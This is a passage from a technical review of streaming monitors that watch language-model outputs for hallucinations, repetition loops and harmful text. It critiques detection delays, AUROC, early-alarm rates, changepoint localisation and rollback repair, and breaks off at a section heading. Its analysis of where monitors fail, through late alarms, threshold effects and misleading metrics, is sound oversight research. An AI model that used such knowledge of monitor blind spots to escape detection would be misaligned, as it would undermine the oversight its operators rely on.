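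Better features are the remaining option, and Itkin concludes that they matter more than a deeper network. In the companion paper, though, Itkin found little useful information in the model's activations. Networks that processed activations had AUROCs of 0.64 on Llama 2 and 0.63 on Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.83 for the 33 features. Combining the two was worse than using the features alone, and trying each of the Llama model's 32 layers separately didn't help. Obeso and colleagues had much better results with probes, but trained them on labels for fabricated entities instead of conflicts with a source document, so the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

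Attention features look more promising. The companion paper also runs the text through a separate 14-billion-parameter model and measures how much that model attends to the source document rather than to the earlier output. Adding these features raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.866 on outputs from open models. That network used later words as well as earlier ones, so the gain may be smaller in a live monitor, and a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a shorter delay.

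### Doubts about the 1.3-token floor

The size of the shortfall depends on the floor, which Itkin calculates by applying Lorden's asymptotic formula at a run length of only 100. For some scores, this introduces little error. If the scores were independent and normal with a divergence of 3.5 nats, a simple threshold would detect the failure in about 1.6 tokens at that run length. That count includes the onset token, as in Lorden's definition, while Itkin counts an alarm at the onset as a delay of zero.

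For other scores, the formula can greatly underestimate the delay. Suppose one hallucinated token in ten provides 35 nats of evidence and the others provide almost none. The average is still about 3.5 nats, so the formula still gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. No monitor could respond before the first informative token, which would be the tenth on average. A delay of around ten tokens would therefore be nearly optimal, and the monitor would not be missing any information.

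Real features may lie somewhere between these cases. Itkin found that differences in the features' means account for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats, and the rest comes from differences in their spread and shape. Rare extreme values could produce that pattern. The 3.5 figure also comes from the model with separate normal distributions, which performed very badly as a CUSUM. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring data points, roughly agreed, giving 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens, but it also gave a negative value for random features.

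The published floors are also inconsistent with one another. Itkin lists 0.9, 1.3 and 1.2 tokens for run lengths of 50, 100 and 200, but a true floor can't fall as the run length grows, because a longer run length means rarer false alarms. The formula with 3.5 nats gives 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5.

Itkin acknowledges that correlated features carry less evidence per token than independent ones, and concludes that the true gap is at least as large as the reported one. But less evidence per token would raise the true floor above 1.3 tokens, so the gap between it and the measured 11.5 seems to be smaller than reported.

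### Why the first wrong token stands out

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) report results from the same dataset that would also fit an uneven supply of evidence. They recomputed the output scores for every token in the responses of four open models (three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral model). They then grouped the tokens of 6,857 hallucinated passages by position in the passage and compared each group with all the healthy tokens. Entropy had an AUROC near 0.8 at the first token but close to chance afterwards. None of the other signals they tried did much better on the later tokens.

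An AUROC of 0.8 is too low for a reliable alarm, even at the first hallucinated token. If entropy were normally distributed with the same spread for healthy tokens and first hallucinated tokens, a threshold that 1% of healthy tokens crossed would catch about 13% of the first hallucinated ones. A threshold strict enough to interrupt only 5% of healthy 120-token outputs would catch under 2%.

The comparison may also exaggerate how unusual the first token is. Many hallucinated passages probably begin with a name, a date or a number, and a model is often uncertain at such points even when it gets them right. A fair comparison would use the first tokens of correct names and numbers. Snel and Oh checked whether healthy tokens show a similar pattern, but they grouped them by position in the whole response, which gives little information about where phrases begin. If correct phrases also start with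 high entropy, a monitor would raise many of its false alarms at their first tokens.

The small advantage of later tokens over chance may partly reflect Snel and Oh's choice to reverse a signal's direction when its average AUROC was below 0.5. The result for the first token also varied widely between responses, so an operator monitoring one answer can't count on a clear signal at that token.

The pattern is less extreme with features that compare the text with its source. In the companion paper, Itkin found that the entropy of TinyLlama, the model that supplied the probabilities, rose from 1.18 to 1.66 nats at the onset, and that fewer words matched the source. The forward-only network's average probability of hallucination rose gradually, from 0.42 before the onset to 0.57 fifteen words into the passage. Only long passages reach the fifteenth word, and they may be easier to detect, which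 could account for part of the rise. Such a small increase helps explain why a monitor has to wait, and why it misses so many onsets when a low threshold would cause too many false alarms.

Both studies also depend on where the annotators placed the onset. According to *RAGTruth* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, two people labelled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of passages. Moving the onset by two or three words noticeably changes a delay of 11.5 words, and it matters even more when the alarm is close to the onset. If an annotator marks the onset two words too late, an alarm at the first truly wrong word counts as a miss, and Itkin's average counts every remaining word of the output as delay.

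## Whether alarms can come before the failure begins

Itkin counts an alarm before the onset of a failure as a miss. But an operator who wants to stop a failure before the model writes any of it needs these early alarms, and needs them more often than they would occur by chance. De Negri and colleagues built PREWARN to measure whether alarms meet this standard and tested it on repetition loops.

They sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from each of three models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. An output fails if it enters a loop and is still looping at the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the outputs that reached the limit, and a human reviewer checked each label and the point where each loop began in the test sets. On the 365 prompts in the main test set, Apertus produced 116 loops, Llama 284 and Mistral 315, which is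 between 3% and 9% of each model's outputs.

For each monitor, the team chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of healthy validation outputs raised an alarm, and used it unchanged on the test set. For each failing output, they then subtracted the position where the failure began from the position of the first alarm.

### A length rule with a near-perfect AUROC

One of the monitors checks only whether the output has reached token 4,096. It gives that token a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. Every looping output reaches the limit, and so does a small share $f$ of healthy ones. The AUROC counts each tie between a failing and a healthy output as half, so

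$$\text{AUROC} = (1-f) + \tfrac12 f = 1 - \tfrac{f}{2}.$$

A rule that raises an alarm when an output reaches the token limit had an AUROC of 0.999 on Apertus, where about 0.2% of healthy outputs reach the limit. On Llama and Mistral, it had the highest AUROC of all the monitors tested. But the alarm comes at the last possible token, which on Apertus is 3,276 tokens after the median onset of failure, so the rule can't warn before a failure begins.

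AUROC doesn't measure whether alarms come before the failure begins, because it uses only the highest token score in each output and ignores where that score occurs. De Negri and colleagues made two altered versions of the scores from three Apertus probes, one that shuffled the scores within each output and one that kept only the highest. Both leave the AUROC unchanged. At a 1% false-alarm limit, 95–96% of first alarms came before the onset in the shuffled version, compared with 1–2% in the highest-score version. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, since it moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the output, but a developer comparing AUROCs could not tell it from a real monitor.

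The same problem affects the choice between real probes. One training method reached an AUROC of 0.9998 on Apertus, and 58% of its first alarms came before the onset. Another had a lower AUROC, 0.9989, but 67% of its first alarms came before the onset.

### How often a random alarm comes first

Suppose a monitor raises one alarm at a random position in an output of 4,096 tokens, and the loop begins at token 800. There are 799 positions before the onset, so the alarm comes first with probability

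$$\frac{799}{4096} \approx 0.195,$$

or about 20%. If the loop began at token 2,000 instead, the probability would be 49%. A raw share of early alarms therefore means little unless we know where the onsets are.

The reference monitor in PREWARN flags each token with the same small probability $q$, chosen so that it meets the false-alarm limit. If it raises an alarm within $T$ tokens, the first one precedes an onset at token $o$ with probability

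$$\frac{1-(1-q)^{o-1}}{1-(1-q)^{T}},$$

which is close to $(o-1)/T$ when $q$ is tiny. At the 5% limit on Apertus, $q$ is about 0.000094, and the figure for an onset at token 800 rises from 20% to 23%, because the first of several alarms tends to be early. Averaged over the actual onsets, the chance level is 25% for Apertus, 34% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

These percentages cover only the loops on which the random monitor raises an alarm, which is about a third of them. The probes raise one on nearly every loop, so a second useful reference is a hypothetical monitor that always detects a loop just after it starts and otherwise raises false alarms at random with probability $q$ per token. Its first alarm would come before the onset only if a false alarm fell in the earlier text, which would happen on about 8% of Apertus loops, 10% of Llama loops and 6% of Mistral loops.

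This second reference explains why some simple detectors seem to do worse than chance. On Apertus, a rule that counts repeated n-grams raised 14% of its first alarms before the onset, compared with 25% for random alarms. Its share was lower because it reliably detected loops that the random monitor would have missed.

### Early alarms on three models

The table gives results for frozen probes, which use the model's unchanged activations. The second and third columns give the share of loops with an alarm, and the fourth gives the share expected from the imaginary detector that raises false alarms at random. Negative numbers in the last column are leads.

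| Model and false-alarm limit | Frozen probe first alarm before onset | Random alarms | Detector with random false alarms | Median alarm minus onset, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 1% | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.02 | +38 |
| Apertus, 5% | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −172 |
| Apertus, 10% | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −253 |
| Llama, 1% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.02 | +250 |
| Llama, 5% | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.10 | −137 |
| Llama, 10% | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 | −368 |
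| Mistral, 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | +300 |
| Mistral, 5% | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.06 | +108 |
| Mistral, 10% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.12 | +57 |

At the 5% limit, the probes raise an alarm before most loops begin on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral, the probe still detects 99% of loops, but the median alarm comes 108 tokens after the onset. All three probes raise far more early alarms than a good detector would from random false alarms, which suggests that something in the text before a loop raises their scores.

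The results depend heavily on how many false alarms the operator will accept. On Llama, tightening the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% cuts the share of early alarms from 59% to 18%. Loops are also rare. In 1,000 Apertus outputs like those in the test, about 32 would loop and the probe would warn before 21 of them, but it would also interrupt about 54 healthy outputs.

The 66% for Apertus is based on 116 loops, which gives a margin of sampling error of about nine percentage points in either direction if the loops are independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because ten answers come from each prompt.

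At the 5% limit, none of the untrained monitors had many more early alarms than the random monitor. The best ones, which measure how much of the last few thousand tokens repeats earlier text, reached 30% early alarms on Apertus, 36% on Llama and 20% on Mistral. At the 10% limit they did better on Llama, with 52–53% early alarms against a chance level of 37%, so long-run repetition may be a weak early sign of failure there.

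How much it helps to have an alarm before the failure begins depends on the failure. On Apertus, one of the repetition rules caught every loop, with a median alarm 230 tokens after the onset. The median loop ran for 3,276 tokens, so stopping at that alarm would avoid about 93% of the wasted text. If the aim is to save computing time, a late alarm is therefore nearly as good as an early one. An early alarm matters more for harmful text, because a single sentence may be enough to do the damage.

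### What adapters and longer runs of flags change

Adding adapters to the layers below a probe more than doubled the share of the warning window (the 256 tokens before the failure begins) that the probe flagged. The table compares frozen and adapted probes at the same layer and a 5% false-alarm limit.

| Probe | Warning window flagged | Earlier text flagged | First alarm before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
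| Apertus, frozen | 19% | 6% | 66% |
| Apertus, adapted | 52% | 35% | 70% |
| Llama, frozen | 9% | 3% | 59% |
| Llama, adapted | 49% | 24% | 66% |
| Mistral, frozen | 3% | 5% | 26% |
| Mistral, adapted | 15% | 14% | 31% |

The share of early alarms rose much less than the share of flagged tokens. Most of the extra flags fell in outputs that already had a flag before the onset, and a second flag can't make the first alarm earlier. Many also came more than 256 tokens before the loop. On Mistral, the adapted probe flagged the warning window hardly more often than the text before it, so its flags are little help in predicting when the loop will start. Reading the adapted probe at a different layer raised Mistral's share of early alarms to 39%, but the median alarm was still 44 tokens late.

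De Negri and colleagues also tested a persistence rule, under which the monitor raises an alarm only after 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row. Under this rule, isolated flags on healthy outputs no longer count as false alarms, so the same 5% limit allows a lower threshold. With a run of 64, the frozen Apertus probe flagged 72% of the warning window, up from 19%. This was slightly more than the adapted probe flagged under the same rule, so the adapters' clearest advantage on Apertus disappears.

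The lower threshold didn't produce earlier warnings, because the alarm must wait for the run to finish. On Mistral, the frozen probe's coverage of the warning window rose from 3% to 41%, while its share of early alarms stayed at 26%. The adapted Apertus probe's median lead shrank from 214 tokens to 177. An operator who acts on the first alarm should therefore judge a monitor by when that alarm comes, since the number of flagged tokens can grow more than tenfold without changing the alarm's timing.

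### New kinds of prompts

The researchers excluded two sources of prompts from training, one of competitive programming problems and one of medical questions. On these prompts, the frozen probes' share of early alarms fell from 66% to 46% on Apertus, from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral, and the median alarm came after the onset on all three models.

Part of this decline may come from the threshold rather than the probe. The frozen probes raised false alarms on only 0.3% of healthy outputs from the new sources, far below the 5% limit. Their share of early alarms on the new sources is close to the 43%, 18% and 8% they achieved on familiar sources at a 1% limit. An operator who recalibrated on healthy outputs from the new sources could lower the threshold and probably recover some of the lost warnings, although the study did not test this.

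Adapted probes did better overall, but their results were uneven. On Apertus, they warned before nearly all 24 loops, 23 of which came from the programming problems. On Llama, an adapted probe at layer 6 warned before 95% of loops in programming answers but only 2% of those in medical answers, so the 53% average is a poor estimate for either kind. On Mistral, three training runs of an adapted probe averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. The operator would therefore have to test the particular probe on the kind of prompt they expect before using it.

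### A coming loop or a long output

A probe can warn of a loop before it begins without detecting any sign of it, simply by tracking how long the output has been running. Looping outputs run to the length limit, while most healthy ones end much earlier, so this alone could separate the two fairly well.

We can use the reference monitors to estimate when loops start and how long healthy outputs are. The rule that waits for token 4,096 has a median delay of 3,276 tokens on Apertus, 2,958 on Llama and 3,688 on Mistral, so the median loop starts at about token 820, 1,140 and 410, respectively. The per-token flagging rate that brings the random monitor to its 5% limit implies that healthy outputs average roughly 550, 600 and 500 tokens. The median loop therefore starts well after the average healthy output ends on Apertus and Llama, but before it ends on Mistral, the only model on which the probes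 rarely warn. We would expect this if length contributed to the warnings, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

The result for Llama on the new prompts also fits this explanation. Its median onset there was at about token 330 instead of 1,140, and its early alarms fell to 20%. The strict threshold would also explain that drop, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart using the published averages.

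Length alone probably can't explain the results on Apertus. To precede half of the Apertus loops, an alarm at a fixed position would have to sound before token 820. If healthy lengths were roughly exponential with a mean of 550, about 22% of healthy outputs would reach that point and trigger the alarm, well above the 5% limit. Staying within the limit would mean delaying the alarm until about token 1,650, after most loops had begun. The frozen probe warned before 66% of the loops. The study didn't include a monitor based only on position, which would have been a valuable comparison. Its only length rule waits for the final token.

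The pattern of flags gives mixed evidence on whether alarms can come before the failure. On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probes flagged tokens in the warning window at about three times the rate in earlier text, and flags became more common as the onset approached. Some of this increase may be due to output length, because tokens near the onset are also later in the output, and every probe flagged more tokens in healthy outputs the longer they ran.

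On Apertus, the adapted probes flagged looping outputs more often, even a thousand tokens before the loop began, than they flagged healthy outputs at any of the first 2,048 positions, so length can't explain the difference. The probes may have detected early that the output would go wrong, perhaps because the problem was too hard for the model. On Llama, the probes flagged healthy outputs just as often once those outputs were long enough, so length remains a plausible explanation for many of the flags.

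The training target also affects how often alarms come early. When De Negri and colleagues trained a probe to recognise only tokens inside the loop, 54% of its first alarms on Apertus still came before the onset. When they also labelled the preceding 256 tokens as positive, 66% did. Most of the early alarms therefore did not depend on teaching the probe to anticipate the loop. The text before a loop may already resemble a loop, or both kinds of probe may respond to length.

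### How the onset changes every lead

In PREWARN, the onset is the start of a loop's first pass. If the loop were 150 tokens long and an annotator instead marked the start of the second pass, where repetition first appears, the same alarms would come 150 tokens earlier relative to the onset. Mistral's median would change from 108 tokens late to 42 tokens early.

Corrections to individual labels can matter nearly as much. The reviewers moved the onset by at least 256 tokens in 13 of the 139 Apertus loops from both test sets. In ten of these, the language model had placed the onset between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late, so alarms raised after the loop began looked like early warnings. On the new prompts, the frozen Apertus probe had a median lead of 68 tokens with the original labels and a median delay of 33 tokens with the corrected ones. That set contained only about 25 loops, so a few corrections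 could reverse the result.

### Leads of more than a thousand tokens

Work on reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, has found much longer lead times. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) study loops in which a model repeats whole sentences while stuck on a problem. They average the model's last-layer activations over each sentence and pass the result to a linear classifier. The classifier's scores go into a CUSUM with a reference value $r$, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum stays above its threshold for several sentences in a row.

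Across eight models, this monitor raised an alarm before 64–76% of loops, with average leads of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. It also raised false alarms on 24–34% of healthy outputs. Without the requirement for consecutive sentences, it warned before 72–86% of loops but interrupted 40–62% of healthy outputs. The probes in PREWARN warned before a similar share of loops with about 10% false alarms, but they were tested on different models (Apertus and Llama) and shorter outputs.

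The lead times are not comparable either. Duan and colleagues average only over alarms that came before the onset, while PREWARN takes the median over all first alarms in failing outputs. Suppose the first alarms in five failing outputs come 1,800, 1,400 and 100 tokens before the onset, and 50 and 200 tokens after it. The median lead is 100 tokens, but the average lead among the early alarms is 1,100.

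A long average lead can also arise by chance. If loops began at token 3,400, an alarm at a random earlier position would have an average lead of 1,700 tokens. The better evidence of a signal is that the monitor raised alarms much more often before loops than on healthy outputs. On one 7-billion-parameter model, for example, it raised an alarm before 74% of loops and on 24% of healthy outputs.

The false alarms may arise partly because the reference value $r$ is the mean score on healthy outputs, which makes the mean increment on healthy text zero instead of negative. Siegmund's approximation then gives an average run length of about $b^2$ sentences before a false alarm, where $b$ is the threshold (plus its correction) in standard deviations of the score. This length grows only with the square of the threshold, so false alarms would accumulate on long healthy outputs.

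The second detail, the threshold, is harder to reconcile with the results. Duan and colleagues describe setting it at one to two times the highest value seen on held-out healthy outputs, and they sampled 50 healthy outputs per model for calibration. By the rank argument for calibrated thresholds, a new healthy output of the same kind should exceed the highest value in the 50 calibration outputs at most 1/51 of the time, or about 2%. The reported false alarm rates are more than ten times that. Either the healthy test outputs were very different from the calibration outputs, or the threshold was lower than the description suggests.

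The test sets contained roughly equal numbers of looping and healthy outputs, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor raised alarms before 64% of loops and on 30% of healthy outputs. On the benchmark that the team built to provoke loops, about 10% of this model's sampled outputs had sentence loops. At that rate, only one in five alarms would precede a real loop. On a set of graduate-level questions, where 1.5% of outputs looped, only about 3% of alarms would precede one.

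The paper offers evidence that something changes before the text repeats. When Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their activations, the model began to cycle through the same groups while its wording was still changing. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became unusually common just before repetition, as the model repeatedly rechecked its work and started again. Arguably, the reasoning was already going in circles by then. If the annotator placed the onset where the reasoning began to circle, some alarms that now come long before the onset would come after it.

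### Early alarms on harmful text

Monitors for harmful text have the clearest need for early warnings, but the usual measures reveal little about whether they provide any. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) classifies every token and stops the output once it has counted $k$ harmful ones. In tests with $k$ up to 10, raising $k$ increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The count never falls, so isolated mistakes add up over a long harmless output.

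On average, the monitor stopped harmful outputs after 18% of their tokens. Whether that is early depends on where the harm began. Harmful outputs in the dataset average about 416 words in 21 sentences, and 46% of the sentences are harmful. If those sentences were spread at random, nearly half the outputs would be harmful from the first sentence, and on average only about 21 words would come before the harm. An alarm at 18% comes after about 75 words, which would be roughly 54 words after the harm began. Harmful sentences probably cluster, which would put many onsets later. Li and colleagues could have measured the delay directly, because they had labels for individual words.

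The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) locates the harm by sentence. An alarm counts as a hit only if the first flagged token falls inside the sentence that annotators marked as unsafe, which happened in about 86% of cases. In a more complex condition, 66.8% of cases were flagged within the first 128 tokens, a measure that doesn't depend on where the unsafe text begins.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, try to forecast harm before it appears. For an unfinished answer $y_{\le t}$ to a prompt $x$, their monitor, StreamGuard, estimates

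$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde y)\,\bigr],$$

where $\tilde y$ is a possible continuation and $O$ is a safety judge's score for the completed answer. To create training targets, they have four models write four continuations each from the same point and average the judge's 16 scores. An opening such as "The" then gets a low target even if the answer it came from turned harmful, because most continuations are harmless. Instructions that nearly always lead to harm get a high target before the harmful part appears.

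StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard were compared on 813 unsafe answers. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence.

| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard's advantage comes from missing fewer answers. Among the answers each monitor caught, 97.4% of StreamGuard's alarms and 97.6% of Qwen3Guard's were on time, so forecasting did not make alarms more timely by this measure. The test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the first sentence is already unsafe in 91% of the answers, which leaves no earlier sentence in which to warn. A monitor that always raised an alarm on the second token would also score close to 100%, because every answer in the set is unsafe. On a separate set of harmless answers chosen to look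 suspicious, the two monitors had false-alarm rates of 4.5% and 4.6%.

When Kavumba and colleagues used the worst of the 16 continuations as the target instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on the harmless answers also rose, from 4.5% to 6.8%.

Forecasting by continuation could also help explain why the Mistral probes triggered so few early alarms. Suppose 16 fresh continuations start 200 tokens before a Mistral loop, and only three of them loop. Then the loop was not yet determined at that point, and an alarm there would be wrong about four times in five, however good the probe. If 15 of them looped, the text would already contain enough information to predict the loop, and the probe would have missed it.

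## Tracing an alarm back to its source and repairing the output

An alarm marks the token at which the evidence reached the threshold, but the failure has usually begun some tokens earlier. An operator who only wants to stop the output can ignore this delay. To repair the output, they have to decide how far back to delete, because an error that stays in the text will influence the new continuation.

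### The last zero of a CUSUM

CUSUM estimates where the drift began without extra computation. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and the first eight increments are as shown in the table. The last row gives the sum of the increments from each token to the alarm.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increment | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
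| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Plain sum | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Total from here to token 8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The alarm comes at token 8. The CUSUM was last at zero at token 4, so the estimated onset is token 5. Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, credit this estimator to Page's 1954 paper. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) derives the same answer from the plain sum, which is lowest just before the estimated onset, here −0.9 at token 4. If the increments are true log-likelihood ratios, token 5 is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the onset that makes the observed scores most probable.

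The most probable onset may be only slightly more probable than others. In the last row, the scores are only about 1.1 times as probable under an onset at token 5 as under one at token 3 (a difference of 0.1 nats). If the failure began somewhere in these eight tokens and every position was equally likely beforehand, the probability is 25% for token 5 and 23% for token 3. The CUSUM correctly detects that something changed, but an operator who deletes everything from token 5 onwards has a 60% chance of leaving some of the failure in place.

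### When the estimate is wrong

Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, measured these errors in simulations. One of his settings matches the invented example used earlier for CUSUM, where the mean increment is −0.5 before the onset and +0.5 after it. With a threshold of 10, the estimate missed the true position by about 3 tokens on average. When the means were −0.25 and +0.25, the average error was 10 to 12 tokens. For means of $-m$ and $+m$, Wu's approximation is

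$$\text{average error} \approx \frac{3}{4m^2} - \frac18,$$

so a signal half as strong makes the error about four times as large, as it does the detection delay.

Generating more tokens after the alarm would not help much in locating where the drift began. According to *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022), the accuracy of the estimated location depends mainly on the size of the change, because the observations closest to the change carry most of the information about its position. A higher alarm threshold makes a false alarm less likely, but the tokens added by the longer wait are far from the onset.

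The estimate is also systematically early if the failure is stronger than the operator designed the CUSUM for, and late if it is weaker. When the failing mean in Wu's simulations was +1.0 instead of +0.5, the estimate was about 1.6 tokens too early on average. A strong failure lifts the sum away from zero immediately, so if a chance rise was already under way at the onset, the last zero lies before that rise. A weak failure lets the sum fall back to zero after the onset. With a failing mean of +0.3, Wu's approximation puts the estimate about 3.4 tokens too late, and a late estimate does more harm to the repair than an early one.

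Emura and Ho studied the same problem in factory inspection, with a CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the defect rate from 10% to 13%. When the true rate rose above 13%, the CUSUM's last zero placed the change too early. An alternative method that also estimates the new defect rate from the data placed it slightly too late. A weighted average of the two estimates was usually less biased.

Text adds problems that these simulations leave out. Correlated scores produce longer chance rises, which can merge with the real one and move the last zero far before the onset. If the output gets worse gradually, there is no single onset to find. The CUSUM also locates the change in the score, which may not be where the error is. With a repetition count, for example, the last zero would normally come at least one cycle after the annotated onset of a loop. After a false alarm, the CUSUM still has a last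 zero, even though there is no onset.

### A range of possible onsets

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, replace the single estimate with a set of positions. They consider each token $k$ up to the alarm and measure the evidence against an onset there. If the true onset came earlier, the tokens just before $k$ should look like failing text. If it came later, the tokens from $k$ onwards should at first look healthy. When both score distributions are known, the evidence against $k$ is the larger of

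$$\max_{j<k}\sum_{i=j}^{k-1}Y_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{j\ge k}\left(-\sum_{i=k}^{j}Y_i\right),$$

where $Y_i$ is the log-likelihood ratio of token $i$. The set keeps $k$ if this evidence is below $\ln(2/(\alpha r_k))$. Here $r_k$ is the probability that healthy text reaches token $k$ without an earlier alarm, and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error.

For the eight tokens in the table, $r_k$ is close to one, so the limit at $\alpha = 0.05$ is about $\ln 40 = 3.7$. The evidence is strongest against token 8, at 2.7, which is below the limit, so the 95% set contains all eight tokens. Even an 80% set would exclude only token 8.

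The guarantee covers only alarms at or after the onset. Saha and Ramdas prove that a set drawn from the text so far can't have a 95% guarantee over all alarms if the monitor eventually raises a false alarm on every endless healthy stream. After a false alarm, the true onset, if there is one, is in text the model hasn't written yet. A monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5% avoids this problem, and the overall guarantee is at least $0.95 \times 0.95$, or about 90%.

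For a repair, the earliest position in the set matters most, because the operator can treat everything before it as healthy at a known risk. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, construct such a lower limit without knowing either score distribution. To test a candidate $k$, they rank each score among those since $k$ and turn the rank into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. If the failure began at $k$, all these scores come from failing text and $p$ is uniformly distributed. If healthy tokens follow $k$, the later, failing tokens rank unusually high. In their experiments, each token multiplies the evidence against $k$ by

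$$1 + \lambda(p - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Each token can multiply the evidence by at most 1.5, so it takes at least eight tokens to reach 20, the level required for a 95% limit when $r_k$ is close to one. If a monitor detects the failure within a few tokens, this method has too little evidence to exclude many earlier positions.

The method also requires the scores after the onset to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. Token scores rarely satisfy this, because neighbouring scores tend to be correlated, as Itkin's were. An operator could use the lower limit to choose a restart point, but the limit's stated confidence would not hold for such scores.

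### Locating the first wrong step

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, try to locate the error in a chain of reasoning directly. They average the model's activations over each step, score the step, and report the first one whose score reaches a threshold. The alarm position is also the estimated error position, so they don't trace back from it. This can work if the first wrong step stands out by itself, whereas a CUSUM is useful when no single observation does.

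Alvarez and Baheri prove a condition for success. If the first error is at step $n$, the rule finds it with probability at least

$$1 - a - b - (n-1)e^{-\kappa}.$$

$a$ is the chance that the estimated scores are inaccurate, $b$ is the chance that the first wrong step doesn't stand out by the required margin, and $e^{-\kappa}$ is an upper bound on the chance that any one correct step scores too high. If $e^{-\kappa}$ is 1%, 20 correct steps before the error lower the guarantee by 20 percentage points. The guarantee does not cover cases where a wrong step has the same kind of activations as a correct one.

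They built two detectors. The "teacher" needs correctness labels for the steps of the trace it scores, so it can't be deployed. It centres the activations on the average of that trace's correct steps and projects them onto 16 directions in which wrong steps differ most from correct ones. It measures each step's position, how far it moved from the previous step, and how abruptly the movement changed. The "student" learns to reproduce the teacher's scores from the activations alone. It processes the finished trace in both directions, so it can't raise an alarm during generation either.

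The table gives the percentage of traces in which each method identified the first error. ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematical solutions, HaluEval contains generated hallucinations, and TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 68.7 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 93.2 |
| Student | 34.4 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 96.8 |
| Linear probe | 24.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 89.3 |
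| Token entropy | 46.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 68.5 |
| Attention score | 43.8 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

On ProcessBench, the student was less accurate than token entropy. Some of these percentages are also less impressive than they look, since a method can apparently find the first error in many traces without a useful score. On PRM800K, the attention score found it in 49.2% of traces, although its AUROC for telling wrong steps from correct ones was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. This may be because errors tend to occur at similar positions.

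The student did much worse on unfamiliar models. It located 74–76% of first errors when Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested it on the same model, but only 27–35% when they tested it on another. On PRM800K, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 9.7% when they left that dataset out of training. The teacher's accuracy stayed between 72% and 78% across all pairs of models. Alvarez and Baheri conclude that activations contain a stable sign of the first error and that the difficulty is recovering it without labels.

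The teacher's use of labels could also explain part of its stability. Suppose a trace has five correct steps, and the activations of all steps, correct or wrong, come from the same distribution, so there is nothing to detect. The correct steps will still tend to lie closer to the centre, because the centre is their own average. With 16 independent, normally distributed coordinates, distance from the centre would rank a wrong step above a correct one 78% of the time. This advantage comes from the labels, so it would transfer perfectly to any model or dataset. A test with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the stability it explains.

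They found that 83.9% of first wrong steps lay outside the usual range of correct steps in the projected activations, but only 41.1% of later steps did. Snel and Oh found a similar pattern in entropy within hallucinated passages. If the signal fades after the first error, a monitor that misses that error may raise its alarm much later or not at all.

### How MGT-B rewrites a solution

The later controller, MGT-B by Ettifouri and colleagues, estimates where the drift began and rewrites the text from there. It monitors overlapping windows of 64 tokens, using the combined score and the position-dependent calibration described earlier. After an alarm, it finds the most recent reset of its CUSUM, goes back another 64 tokens and deletes everything after that point.

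The margin covers some of the error in the estimate. A new window starts only every 32 tokens, and a failure near the end of a window may hardly affect that window's score.

When MGT-B deletes a passage, it restores the language model's cache to the restart point. The cache holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens, so if it still included the deleted passage, the next token would depend on that passage. MGT-B also restores the monitor's repetition counts, window features and CUSUM to that point. If it left the CUSUM unchanged, the monitor would probably raise another alarm straight away.

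The model then continues with the temperature set to 0.6, a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, and a block on phrases that looked like part of a loop. The controller ignores alarms for two windows after the restart and makes at most three attempts per solution. The new settings are necessary because a model that returns to the same point with the same probabilities can easily repeat itself.

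### A small gain on one set of problems

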